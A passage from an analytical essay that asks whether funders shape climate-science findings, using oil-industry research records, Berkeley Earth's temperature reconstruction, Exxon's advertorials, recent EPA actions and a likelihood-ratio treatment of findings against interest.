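Two years later the member companies paid Alan Oppenheim and William Donn of Columbia University to review the existing climate models. The models' estimates of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 0.6°C in one simple type to between 2 and 3.5°C in general circulation models. Nelson, who distrusted models, said that the task force gave the reviewers no guidance and changed nothing in their report. Anthony Del Genio, a NASA climate modeller, told Inside Climate News (*Oil Industry Group's Own Report Shows Early Knowledge of Climate Impacts*) that the physics was accurate but that the review was too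 uncritical of the simple models. A reader could have cited the review for a low estimate, though Oppenheim and Donn wrote that every model predicted some warming.

The task force did use its own calculation on one question. Two government geologists had estimated that oil from shale would release three to five times as much carbon dioxide as ordinary oil. In its reply to the Department of Energy, the task force used Shaw's figures to give a lower estimate and called several of the geologists' assumptions unrealistic. The lower estimate suited companies investing in synthetic fuels, but the department also thought the geologists' figures were too high, so self-interest is not the only explanation.

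The API did not pass Laurmann's warning on to the public. That August it published a booklet promoting coal and synthetic fuels. The booklet named the astronomer Carl Sagan among scientists who were "more sanguine" about carbon dioxide, but Franta showed in *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* (2021) that Sagan had not expressed that view.

### Total, Elf and Shell

In 1971 the French oil company Total printed a warning in its magazine by François Durand-Dastès, an academic who studied the climate of India. He expected carbon dioxide to reach 400 parts per million around 2010 (it did so in 2015) and the atmosphere to warm by 1 to 1.5°C, possibly with catastrophic rises in sea level.

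Durand-Dastès told Bonneuil, Choquet and Franta that such figures were more or less common in the journals of the time (*Early warnings and emerging accountability*, 2021). The article therefore summarised outside science. It was also public, since Total printed about 6,000 copies of the magazine and anyone could read it in the French National Library. The magazines of Total and Elf, a French rival that Total later absorbed, did not cover the subject from 1972 to 1988.

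Bernard Tramier, Elf's environmental director, recalled first grasping the seriousness of global warming at a 1984 industry meeting in Houston, where Exxon's representatives explained it. Two years later he told Elf's executive committee that all models predicted warming, though the amount was undetermined, and that the industry should prepare to defend itself. Bonneuil and colleagues describe Elf as partly repeating what it had heard from Exxon, so its agreement can hardly be counted as an independent finding.

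Shell's best-known report, *The Greenhouse Effect* (1988), is more detailed. A working group finished it in 1986 for Shell's environmental committee, and the company issued it two years later, marked confidential. Much like Exxon's scientists, the group thought that any warming would be undetectable before the end of the century. It also thought that by then it might be too late to stop the warming.

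Climate Files' *1988 Shell Confidential Report "The Greenhouse Effect"* describes Shell's report as a thorough review of the scientific literature. The report's main new calculation was of Shell's own contribution to emissions. Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show* says the company's oil, gas and coal accounted for 4 per cent of the world's carbon emissions in 1984. That figure is relevant to arguments about responsibility, but it is not an independent estimate of how much the planet would warm.

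### The carmakers and the Global Climate Coalition

Ford and General Motors, whose cars burned fossil fuels, both employed scientists who did original climate research, as E&E News reported in 2020. In 1956, the physicist Gilbert Plass published a calculation that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 3.6°C. He had begun this research before he joined a division of Ford that year, and he continued to publish on it there. At General Motors, Ruth Reck used Manabe and Wetherald's model to study how airborne particles affect temperatures near the poles, and published the results in *Science* in 1975.

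Supran dates Ford's knowledge of the problem to 1961 and General Motors' to 1975, but "knowledge" can mean very little in such lists. Plass already believed carbon dioxide would warm the planet when Ford hired him, and his employment there doesn't show what he told the company's directors, if anything. His calculation is evidence about the climate, but Ford was not responsible for it.

The Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group set up in 1989, represented oil, coal and car companies, including Exxon. In its public material, the coalition said that the role of greenhouse gases in climate change was not well understood. In December 1995 Leonard Bernstein, then at Mobil, circulated a draft primer on the science among the coalition's technical advisers. The draft said that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect, and the potential for human emissions to affect the climate, "is well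 established and cannot be denied".

The coalition's draft primer also reviewed the main contrarian theories, including two from people who make the funding claim. It found only weak evidence for Lindzen's idea that changes in water vapour would limit the warming. It also said that Michaels's questions about the temperature record were not a convincing argument against greenhouse warming. The coalition's managers had this section removed before the primer went to members, as Andrew Revkin of *The New York Times* reported in 2009.

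The primer contained no new research or projections, and it said that nobody could yet predict the size or timing of the change. It is valuable as evidence because the advisers who wrote it worked for the companies that stood to gain most if Lindzen and Michaels were right. They were writing for their own side and still found the arguments unconvincing.

### Berkeley Earth

Exxon's projections look accurate because they match the measured temperatures. But the best-known temperature records come from publicly funded groups, such as NASA and the University of East Anglia. A critic who thinks grants have corrupted the projections can say the same of the measurements. By 2009 many critics were arguing that cities had grown up around the thermometers, that many American weather stations were badly placed, and that the compilers used too few stations and adjusted the readings too freely.

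Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought these objections deserved an answer. In 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to build a new record. Robert Rohde was the lead scientist. The team also included Saul Perlmutter, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year, and Judith Curry, the climatologist who later welcomed Wojick and Michaels's paper on federal funding.

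The project raised about $623,000 for its first phase. The Charles Koch Charitable Foundation gave $150,000, the largest private donation. Its founder ran Koch Industries, which owns oil refineries and pipelines, and he had long supported groups that disputed climate science. The project also received about $189,000 from a federal laboratory and $100,000 from a fund backed by Bill Gates. The donors had no control over what the team published.

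The team gathered records from more than 36,000 stations, about five times as many as the main existing collection of monthly data. They treated the temperature at place x and time t as a sum of three parts:

T(x, t) = θ(t) + C(x) + W(x, t).

Here θ is the average over all land, C is the normal climate of the place, and W is the local weather. Each station's record also has its own baseline, because a thermometer on a sunny wall reads higher than one in a field.

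Other groups looked for sudden jumps in a station's record, such as those caused by moving the thermometer, and adjusted the readings to remove them. Berkeley Earth instead split the record at the jump and treated the two pieces as separate stations. If a move makes a thermometer read 1°C higher, the second piece gets a baseline 1°C higher, and the move adds nothing to θ. Berkeley Earth also gave less weight to stations whose readings were inconsistent with those of nearby stations.

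Cutting does not remove gradual errors, such as those caused by a town growing around a thermometer, so the team tested for those separately. They compared the results from all stations with those from very rural stations alone. If urban heating had inflated the record, the full set would have shown faster warming. The difference was −0.10 ± 0.24°C per century, so they found no such effect.

*A New Estimate of the Average Earth Surface Land Temperature Spanning 1753 to 2011* (2013), by Rohde, Muller and their colleagues, reported that the land had warmed by 0.90 ± 0.05°C between the 1950s and the 2000s, close to what the publicly funded groups had found. Muller had told Congress in March 2011 that a preliminary analysis of 2 per cent of the data gave a similar result.

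### What Berkeley Earth could and could not test

The evidence on the cause of the warming is weaker. The team tried to reproduce 250 years of land temperatures by adding together the effects of volcanic eruptions and the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration. This combination fitted the record well, and including changes in the sun did not improve the fit. Muller wrote in *The New York Times* in July 2012 that humans were "almost entirely the cause".

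The fit gave 3.1 ± 0.3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. This is close to the 3°C that Exxon had borrowed, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The fit covers only land, which warms faster than the sea, leaves out warming still delayed by the oceans, and uses carbon dioxide to represent every human influence. Any other cause that had grown along a similar curve would also have fitted. Curry, who had declined to be an author of this paper, called the analysis far too simple and unconvincing. The fit is evidence against the sun as the main cause, because solar activity has not followed the temperature.

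Berkeley Earth tested the selection and adjustment of temperature data, where critics had said the bias lay. If public money had led the compilers of other records to exaggerate past warming, a team that used far more stations and a different method should have found less warming. The team did use many of the same thermometers, so an error built into the instruments would have affected every record. It also made no projections, so it could not show whether the IPCC or Exxon was right about the twenty-first century.

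### The sceptics' response

Anthony Watts, a former television weatherman, had organised volunteers to photograph American weather stations and rate their surroundings. In March 2011, after visiting the project, he wrote on his blog that he would accept "whatever result they produce, even if it proves my premise wrong".

When the first papers came out that October, Watts rejected them. He complained that the team had released them before peer review and had applied his ratings to 60 years of data when his survey could support only 30. The second complaint is reasonable, because a photograph from 2008 is weak evidence of a station's surroundings in 1955. But a paper Watts co-wrote, published earlier that year, covered the 30 years from 1979 and found nearly the same trend in average temperature at good and bad American stations.

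Ross McKitrick, an economist who had long criticised the temperature records, reviewed the urban heating paper twice for a leading journal and later published both reviews, which were critical. The team's papers eventually appeared in a new, little-known journal, which gave sceptics another reason to dismiss them. A spokeswoman for the Koch foundation said in 2011 that its money had not affected the results. She also said, correctly at the time, that the team had not studied the oceans or the cause of the warming.

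Some of Muller's critics denied that he had ever been much of a sceptic. They had a point, since he had accepted for years that carbon dioxide was probably warming the planet, and he said he had been a sceptic only in the scientific sense. His change of mind is therefore weaker evidence than the headlines implied. The data and code, which his team published, matter more.

### How the documents came to light

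The companies in this history are not a random sample. Mother Jones' *What Big Oil Knew About Its Products' Climate Risks—and When* describes how Carroll Muffett, a lawyer then consulting for environmental groups, began a years-long search in 2008 for evidence of what oil companies had known. Muffett, who later led the Center for International Environmental Law, said such documents could support claims against the industry for failing to warn its customers.

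The other documents surfaced in similar ways. Neela Banerjee of Inside Climate News told Truthout (*Exxon's Climate Cover-Up Gets Bigger*) that the API task force's papers turned up during the investigation of Exxon. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found the Columbia review in a university library. Jelmer Mommers, a Dutch journalist, obtained Shell's report, which appeared online while Californian cities and counties were suing the company. The Global Climate Coalition's primer emerged from a lawsuit over car emissions. Franta discloses that he has consulted on climate litigation. The archive that published Shell's papers asked readers to send in more, in an appeal reproduced in DeSmog's *New Internal Shell Oil Climate Documents Revealed* (2018).

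A search like this can make agreement look more common than it was. Suppose ten companies had studied carbon dioxide and five had decided it was harmless. People looking for proof that the industry knew of the danger would publish only the other five companies' papers, and readers would see all five agreeing with the academics. The dates also keep moving earlier as the search continues. In 2023 Supran and colleagues wrote that Shell had known since at least the 1980s and Ford since at least the 1970s. A year later Supran gave 1975 for Shell and 1961 for Ford.

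The companies hold most of the archives, so they could correct a one-sided picture. An oil company accused of hiding a danger would benefit from releasing a 1980 memo in which its own scientists found no danger. But its lawyers may prefer to release nothing, so the lack of such memos in public is only modest evidence that they do not exist. Total's archives are partly open to scholars, which is unusual in the industry.

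Selection is a smaller problem for Exxon's own projections. Supran and colleagues took nearly all the company's peer-reviewed papers from lists that ExxonMobil had published, so journalists did not choose the five papers the team scored, although they did choose many of the internal memos. Berkeley Earth avoids the problem altogether because Muller announced the project before he had a result, and if his team had found less warming than NASA had, Watts and his readers would have publicised it widely.

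## Where did interested money lead to different conclusions?

Exxon paid its scientists to study carbon dioxide, and they mostly agreed with academics. It also paid for pamphlets and advertisements on the subject, and the advertisements mostly did not agree with academics. Exxon's money therefore affected what people heard about the climate, but it is difficult to tell whether it changed anyone's findings or only affected which findings reached the public.

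### The company's papers and its advertisements

For their 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes compared 187 documents on climate change that Exxon, Mobil or the merged company produced between 1977 and 2014. They included 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications such as speeches and pamphlets, and 36 advertorials, which are paid advertisements written like opinion articles. The advertorials ran in *The New York Times* from 1989 to 2004.

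They recorded whether each document acknowledged that people were warming the planet, doubted it, did both or took no position. Doubt was reasonable in 1980, so they excused doubts that the world was warming in anything published up to 1990, and doubts that people were the cause in anything up to 1995, the years the IPCC first reached each conclusion.

| Kind of document | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Most of the rest |
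|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 47 of 72 | 83% | 11% acknowledged and doubted it |
| Internal papers | 20 of 32 | 80% | 15% expressed early, excusable doubt |
| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 66% | 17% did both, 17% doubted it |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 12% | 81% doubted it |

The figure for internal papers depends heavily on the allowance. Without it, 18 of them take a position, of which 11 both acknowledge and doubt and only 3 simply acknowledge. Exxon's managers typically read that carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet, but that nobody had yet detected the warming or knew how large it would be. The advertorials repeated the uncertainty but left out the probable warming.

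In 1997, before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on emissions, Mobil wrote in an advertorial, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". The IPCC had reported a discernible human influence on the climate two years earlier. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertorial called "Unsettled Science", with a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the western North Atlantic, that Lloyd Keigwin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution had reconstructed. Keigwin called the company's use of his data "very misleading" because they could not represent the whole planet.

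The two kinds of document also had audiences of very different sizes. Other authors had cited the median peer-reviewed paper 21 times, and Supran and Oreskes infer from this a readership of tens to hundreds. The advertorials reached millions of people and cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars.

### The dispute over the count

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, an expert on this kind of document analysis, to review the study. In her 2018 report, she called it "unreliable, invalid, biased, not generalizable, and not replicable", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. Her main complaint was that Supran and Oreskes had classified the documents themselves. She wrote that the people who do this should not know what the researchers hope to find.

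This is a real weakness. One of the two researchers classified every document. Both then separately classified a random 36 and reached the same overall verdict on 89 per cent of them, but two people with the same expectation can agree and both be wrong. The researchers could have removed the company's name and given the texts to readers who knew nothing of the dispute.

But this kind of bias is unlikely to explain a gap between 83 and 12 per cent. The coders would have had to misread most of the advertorials, which anyone can look up. A later study by the same pair, *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), partly used software to compare the words and topics in 180 of the documents. It found that the company overused some terms in public and avoided others. Neuendorf's objection applies less to that result, although a difference in vocabulary is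 not the same as a contradiction.

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, drew on Neuendorf's report for a comment in the journal that had published the study. He objected that Supran and Oreskes had examined less than 3 per cent of the company's advertorials in the newspaper and had blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil. They answered in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) that at most 4 per cent of the advertorials took any position on global warming, and that going through 1,448 advertisements had made them more confident of their conclusion. They also disclosed, as Swarup had not, that ExxonMobil had paid Neuendorf for the report to use in its defence against lawsuits, and that no journal had reviewed it. Funding is a reason to check both Neuendorf's criticisms and the results of the 2017 study, which the Rockefeller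 Family Fund supported.

Swarup's point about the two companies matters more here. Until they merged in 1999, Mobil placed the advertorials and Exxon employed the climate modellers, so Exxon's memos and Mobil's advertisements cannot show one company contradicting itself.

Supran and Oreskes reply that Mobil knew the science as well. A 1983 Mobil status report gives 1.7 to 3.3°C as the possible warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and warns that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. Exxon also issued its own publications, including a 1996 pamphlet, "Global warming: who's right?", which described the effect of greenhouse gas emissions on the climate as an "unproven theory". The clearest case came after the merger, when ExxonMobil published "Unsettled Science" in 2000 while its scientist Haroon Kheshgi was helping to write the IPCC's 2001 report. That report found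 that people had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

### "Emphasize the uncertainty"

In August 1988, two months after James Hansen testified to Congress, an Exxon public affairs manager named Joseph Carlson drafted a memo on the greenhouse effect. According to Climate Files' *1988 Exxon Memo on the Greenhouse Effect*, Carlson expected the effect to become one of the most significant environmental issues of the 1990s and accepted that the main greenhouse gases came from fossil fuels. The "Exxon Position" he set out was that the company should "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" and resist exaggeration that might lead to the development of uneconomic alternatives to fossil fuels.

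Exxon's scientists had been telling managers about uncertainty for a decade, so Carlson was not asking anyone to invent it. A 1989 internal document describes the potential impacts as possibly "small and manageable" or "profound and irreversible".

But warming could fall at either the high or the low end of the projected range, so the uncertainty is as much a reason for worry as for calm. In his advice, Carlson used it as an argument for waiting.

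The Exxon estimate that came closest to being reassuring was the low range its planners worked out in 1982. Supran and Oreskes report that Henry Shaw presented it at a company conference in 1984 as Exxon's expected warming, beside the higher range from leading research institutions.

The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, took the same approach. In 1998 newspapers obtained a plan that Exxon's lobbyist Randy Randol had helped it prepare. Supran quoted the plan's goal in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee: "Victory will be achieved when average citizens" and the media understood the uncertainties in climate science. Such a plan could work without any scientist changing a result.

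### Willie Soon and Katharine Hayhoe

Industry also paid outside scientists, and one of them reached conclusions that suited it. Willie Soon, then a part-time employee of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, argues that changes in the sun explain most of the recent warming. In February 2015 *The New York Times* reported on documents about his grants that the environmental group Greenpeace had obtained. Soon had accepted more than $1.2 million from the fossil fuel industry over about a decade and had not disclosed this conflict of interest in at least 11 papers. His funders included ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute, the Charles Koch foundation and Southern Company, an electric utility that burned a lot of coal. He called his papers "deliverables" in his correspondence with them.

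Soon said that money had never influenced his research. He may well be right about his own motives, since he was already writing about the sun's effect on climate in the 1990s. The funders could find a scientist who already held a useful view and fund his work, without needing to change his mind. That still alters the literature, because without the grants there would have been fewer papers attributing warming to the sun.

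Exxon's money did not lead Katharine Hayhoe to different conclusions. Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist now at Texas Tech University, is one of the best-known American advocates of action on climate change. Exxon supported some of her early research and, by her account, did not interfere. In 2002 she published a paper with Kheshgi and two of his academic colleagues on replacing coal with natural gas in power stations. They calculated that the switch could make the world slightly warmer for up to 30 years, largely because it would remove sulphur pollution that reflects sunlight, and cooler after that. Exxon sold natural gas, and the predicted early warming would not have helped to market it.

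The Koch foundation's grants show the same contrast. It funded both Soon and Berkeley Earth, which found that the sun did not help explain the warming. In both cases, the source of the money predicts the result poorly. It matters more whether the funder chose a person to support or a question to study. Two scientists are far too few to establish a rule, though, and Hayhoe could not have known about projects that Exxon declined to support.

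### A government that wants a different answer

Michaels blamed the consensus on federal money. If he was right, a federal government that preferred less alarming findings should eventually get them.

A mild version of this test began in 2001, weeks after President George W. Bush took office. Randol sent the White House a memo complaining of "Clinton/Gore carry-overs with aggressive agendas" at the IPCC, according to an article in a hearing record of the U.S. Congress (2021). The panel's chairman, Robert Watson, lost his post in 2002, after the United States backed another candidate. Yet in 2007, six years into an administration that opposed limits on emissions, the IPCC raised its confidence that people had caused most of the recent warming from "likely" to "very likely".

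The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, has gone much further. It set out to repeal the endangerment finding, the 2009 decision by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The agency's power to regulate those gases from vehicles depended on this finding. To support the repeal, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five scientists and economists known for disagreeing with the consensus: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Curry and McKitrick were mentioned earlier, McKitrick as a critic of Berkeley Earth's paper on urban heating. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) report in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that emails show the department wanted the five to supply the EPA with a scientific record for the repeal.

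The group's report, published in July 2025, accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that many models exaggerate the warming and that the economic damage is probably smaller than commonly believed. That position is close to Michaels's. The report also fits the definition of funding-induced bias that he wrote with Wojick, because the department picked the authors and the result served the department. As with Soon, nobody had to change their views, because all five authors had expressed similar ones for years.

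A defender of the funding claim can fairly say that if one government can choose its experts this way, earlier ones could have done the same in the other direction. But the five-person report did not displace the older conclusion. That September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the government, published *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), an assessment of the evidence gathered since 2009. The assessment concluded that the endangerment finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger, and it called the evidence of current and future harm "beyond scientific dispute".

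According to a National Academies news release (2025), two of the institution's own endowment funds sponsored the study. No agency therefore paid for its conclusion, which the government at the time clearly did not want. However, the committee was reviewing existing research, and federal grants had paid for much of it. Michaels could have replied that this earlier funding still influenced the conclusion.

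### What the EPA did with the science

The EPA had relied heavily on the five authors in its draft. When it completed the repeal on 12 February 2026, it said in a footnote that it would not use their report, and it based its case on the wording of the Clean Air Act instead. It now argued, for example, that the law's term "air pollution" covers only pollution with local or regional effects. Guillén and Chemnick write that the agency described the repeal as a question of law, not science.

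The EPA badly wanted a scientific argument, yet it gave up the one it had. Critics had filed many public objections to the report, and environmental groups had warned that the EPA could lose in court if it failed to answer the National Academies. A federal court had also found that the working group broke transparency laws, according to a motion by the states challenging the repeal. Menton (2026), a supporter of the repeal, quotes the motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*. The EPA's retreat shows that the report was a legal liability, but not necessarily that it was wrong.

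In the final rule, EPA economists working for an administration committed to the repeal still published a main estimate that embarrassed the administration. President Trump said the repeal would save $1.3 trillion. The economists put the costs at almost $1.5 trillion through 2055, mainly because drivers would spend more on fuel and repairs, and that sum leaves out any harm to the climate or to health. Under more favourable assumptions they found a net saving of $250 billion with cheaper fuel, or almost $800 billion if they counted only the first two and a half years of fuel spending.

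The states, cities and environmental groups that oppose the repeal are challenging it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Watts Up With That? complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that, six months into the case, the court had not set a timetable for arguments on its substance.

### Has the research followed the money?

The administration has also tried to reduce climate research. In April 2025 it dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the next National Climate Assessment, a review that Congress requires every four years. In its budget request for 2026, it proposed closing NOAA's research office and cutting NASA's spending on Earth science by about half. Congress rejected most of these cuts, but scientists planning their careers would almost certainly have noticed the attempt.

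The funding claim implies that researchers who depend on federal grants should respond to the change of government by finding less warming, or less harm from it. So far, there is no sign that established research groups have lowered their estimates of climate sensitivity. The most prominent American assessment since the change reached the opposite conclusion from the one the claim implies.

This is weak evidence so far. A paper published in 2026 usually reports work funded several years earlier. Other governments still fund the field, and American scientists may expect the next administration to restore what this one cuts. A slow drift towards milder findings over a decade would support Michaels, and two years are not enough to rule it out.

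Cutting a budget also tests only part of the claim. A government that closes a research office gets fewer results, which can leave the public less informed about ice sheets or hurricanes, but it doesn't change scientists' findings. Exxon's record does least to refute this version of the claim, called steering, and on this evidence steering is what governments and companies do most easily.

### What the courts have decided

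Campaigners summarise the case against the company as "Exxon knew". No court has yet ruled on that accusation after a trial, although Exxon's defenders often cite a court that seems to have done so.

In 2018 the New York attorney general sued Exxon under the state's securities laws over its "proxy cost", a price it attached to carbon emissions in its planning to allow for future regulation. The state alleged that Exxon told shareholders it was using one cost but used another internally, making itself look more careful than it was (Insurance Journal, 2020). After a trial in 2019 the judge found that the state had not proved its case. He noted that the case was about securities fraud, not climate change. He did not have to consider what Exxon's scientists had projected in the 1980s, or whether its advertisements had misled the public about the science.

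Massachusetts sued Exxon in October 2019 under its consumer protection law, alleging that the company had known for decades that fossil fuels were changing the climate and had deceived consumers and investors about the risk. Exxon tried to end the case with a state law that protects people from being sued for petitioning the government. It argued that its statements were "made to influence policymakers and the public on energy ...", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. The state's highest court ruled in 2022 that this law does not apply to suits by the attorney general. In April 2026 the two sides were still disputing what evidence Exxon must hand over.

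That fight has made more documents public, as Kusnetz (2026) reports in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*. They include testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist in ExxonMobil's former programme to make fuel from algae. A press release had presented algae as a climate solution that the company would soon produce at scale. Weissman called its statements "patently false" and said he had told the company so. Regunberg (2026) quotes him in *New Documents Expose Exxon's Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence*, but writes as a critic of the company and relies on passages that the state selected. If the passage is representative, the case resembles what happened in the 1990s, in that a company scientist gave an unwelcome answer and the publicity did not reflect it.

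The largest legal question is whether such cases can go ahead. On 5 October 2026 the US Supreme Court heard arguments in a 2018 suit by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, against ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor. The companies say that only federal law can deal with emissions that cross state borders. Boulder's lawyer replied that the case is about deception, not emissions. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) describes several justices as doubtful of the companies' broadest argument, and some as unsure that the court should be hearing the case so early. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so a 4–4 tie is possible.

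*Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling. A broad win for the companies would end many of those claims without any finding about what Exxon knew.

### "It was all in the journals"

Exxon's defenders argue that the company had no secret to keep, because its scientists read the same papers as everyone else, published their own and took part in the IPCC. Andy May, a retired petrophysicist who is sceptical of the consensus, adds in *The Exxon Climate Papers* (2016) that he found no proof of dangerous warming in the company's research. In his view, executives who spoke of uncertainty were therefore not lying.

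Much of this is right, and the company's best-known critics, Supran and Oreskes, accept part of it. ExxonMobil has said that its researchers "mirrored global understanding" of the climate. Supran and Oreskes say this accurately describes its internal papers and scientific publications, and they reject the charge that the company suppressed research. "Exxon knew" is misleading if it suggests that the company discovered global warming and hid it.

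May's argument is weaker for the later statements. In 1985 it was fair to say that nobody had proved dangerous warming, as Exxon's own scientists did, but telling newspaper readers in 1997 that the human role was unknown was much less fair.

If Exxon knew only what was in the journals, as this defence holds, it had no private evidence to justify the doubts it advertised. The fact that the research was published also does little to help the company, because consumer protection law focuses on what an advertisement leads ordinary people to believe, and few of them read scientific journals.

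## What does agreement from a funder with opposite interests prove?

Exxon's defenders say its scientists knew only what was in the journals. If those scientists merely repeated what they had read, their agreement with academics proves almost nothing. It is better evidence against the funding claim if they worked out the answer themselves, for an employer that would have preferred a different one. Stated in full, the argument from Exxon's record is:

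1. Exxon stood to lose money if carbon dioxide turned out to warm the planet a great deal.
2. If funders decided what climate scientists find, Exxon's scientists would have found less warming than publicly funded scientists did.
3. Exxon's scientists were independent enough to have reached a different answer.
4. They reached about the same answer.
5. Therefore, funders do not decide what climate scientists find.

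The agreement is the easiest premise to establish, since Exxon's reported projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade and the academics' averaged 0.19°C. Exxon's interests, the effect of its money and the independence of its scientists are more open to dispute. The conclusion is only about why scientists say what they say, not whether they are right about the climate.

### Why a finding against interest carries extra weight

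American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to their financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The drafting committee assumed that people do not make such statements "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true".

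A finding against interest mainly removes the suspicion that the speaker is lying or shading the truth to gain something. According to a report by the New Jersey Courts, the state's case law considers statements against interest "inherently trustworthy and reliable", but that is too strong for science, where honest people are often wrong. The drafters' notes in the United States Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) list perception, memory and narration as the things to weigh in a witness's testimony. A witness who admits something embarrassing may still have misperceived it, and a scientist who reports an unwelcome result may still have used a bad model.

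When a party's opponent offers the party's own statement in court, as Massachusetts does with Exxon's memos, the judge need not ask whether the statement was against the party's interest. So the use of the memos in lawsuits does not show that they are reliable. But the reasoning behind the hearsay exception for statements against interest is still a useful guide to how much to trust them.

The exception applies only if the statement was damaging when the speaker made it. Roger Cohen's 1982 letter, which reported that his team's results agreed with the consensus, went to a colleague in Exxon's science office and could hurt the company only if it leaked. The reason to believe a private memo is instead that a company gains little by misleading its own managers about a risk. The published papers are better examples of findings against interest, because regulators and journalists could read them.

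The damage must also fall on the speaker. Exxon stood to lose from bad news about carbon dioxide, but its scientists would have suffered only if their managers had punished them for reporting it. At least one of them, Brian Flannery, survived the lay-offs of the mid-1980s and became the company's chief scientist, according to Inside Climate News. His career suggests that Exxon did not penalise its modellers for unwelcome results, and that they risked less by reporting them than a person does by confessing to a crime.

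In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court required judges to apply the against-interest test to each remark separately, so a damaging admission does not make the self-serving remarks around it more credible. Cohen's letter contains both kinds of remark. An oil company would not have welcomed his estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C, but his forecast that the doubling would come in the latter half of the twenty-first century was more convenient. Only the warming estimate should count as more credible because it went against the company's interest.

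### Did Exxon need to want a low number?

Exxon had practical reasons to want the right answer, so its interests were not simply the opposite of a government agency's. But its projections can test the funding claim even if it did not want a low number. According to that claim, scientists find a lot of warming because their funders reward them for it. If so, scientists whose funder did not care about the answer should not exaggerate. Exxon would be a bad test only if it had rewarded high numbers, and any preference it had for low ones makes the test stricter. Its scientists did hope for federal grants until about 1981, but those grants did not depend on the results.

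An exchange in August 1981 shows how a company's preference might have influenced its science. A senior vice-president had asked Edward David, the head of Exxon Research, whether the company's forecasts of fossil fuel use up to 2030 were realistic in view of the greenhouse effect. Werner Glass drafted a reply for David, saying that the changes by 2030 would be "well short of catastrophic". The draft is among the exhibits to Anderson's affidavit. Glass told his colleagues he had made no calculations and was relying on what he thought he had heard them say, and he asked them to criticise the draft.

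Cohen answered four days later that the statement might be "too reassuring". He thought it "distinctly possible" that the warming after 2030 would be catastrophic for a substantial fraction of the world's people, because the climate would still be responding to earlier emissions. Anderson objects that Massachusetts quoted this warning without mentioning that Cohen accepted Glass's phrase as the best guess for 2030 itself. The objection is fair, and the omitted context makes Cohen look less alarmed. Even so, Cohen wanted a senior executive to be given a less comfortable answer. This is only one memo, but we would expect the opposite from a scientist who was telling the company what it wanted to hear.

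### How much one agreement is worth

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the odds one gave a hypothesis beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should give it afterwards:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

All the probabilities in this example are invented, to show how the reasoning works. Suppose that if the consensus tracks the evidence, an independent team at Exxon would agree with it with probability 0.8. The figure is below 1 because honest teams sometimes disagree and because an oil company might lean on its staff. If funding made the consensus, a team with a different funder would agree with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is

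0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the consensus tracks the evidence should now put it at 80 per cent. Someone who started at 10 per cent should now put it at about 31 per cent, so Exxon's agreement should raise their confidence but need not convince them.

An oil company's agreement is evidence against the funding claim because the company would agree with a probability of only 0.2 if the claim were true. Suppose a second university team, dependent on the same federal agencies as the first, would agree with probability 0.8 whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the team's agreement is no evidence against the claim, however careful its work.

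Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, treats a source that may be unreliable as systematically biased, whereas earlier work had treated it as giving random answers. Systematic bias is much closer to what Michaels alleges about federally funded scientists. Sources with the same bias will often agree on a wrong answer, but sources with opposite biases rarely will.

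### The discount for shared origins

Exxon's planners took their climate sensitivity of 3°C from academics, and its modellers worked with Martin Hoffert of New York University. Suppose, then, that there is a one-in-two chance that the team simply inherited the academic answer, in which case it would agree whether or not the answer was right. The probability of agreement becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the consensus tracks the evidence,

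0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if funding made it.

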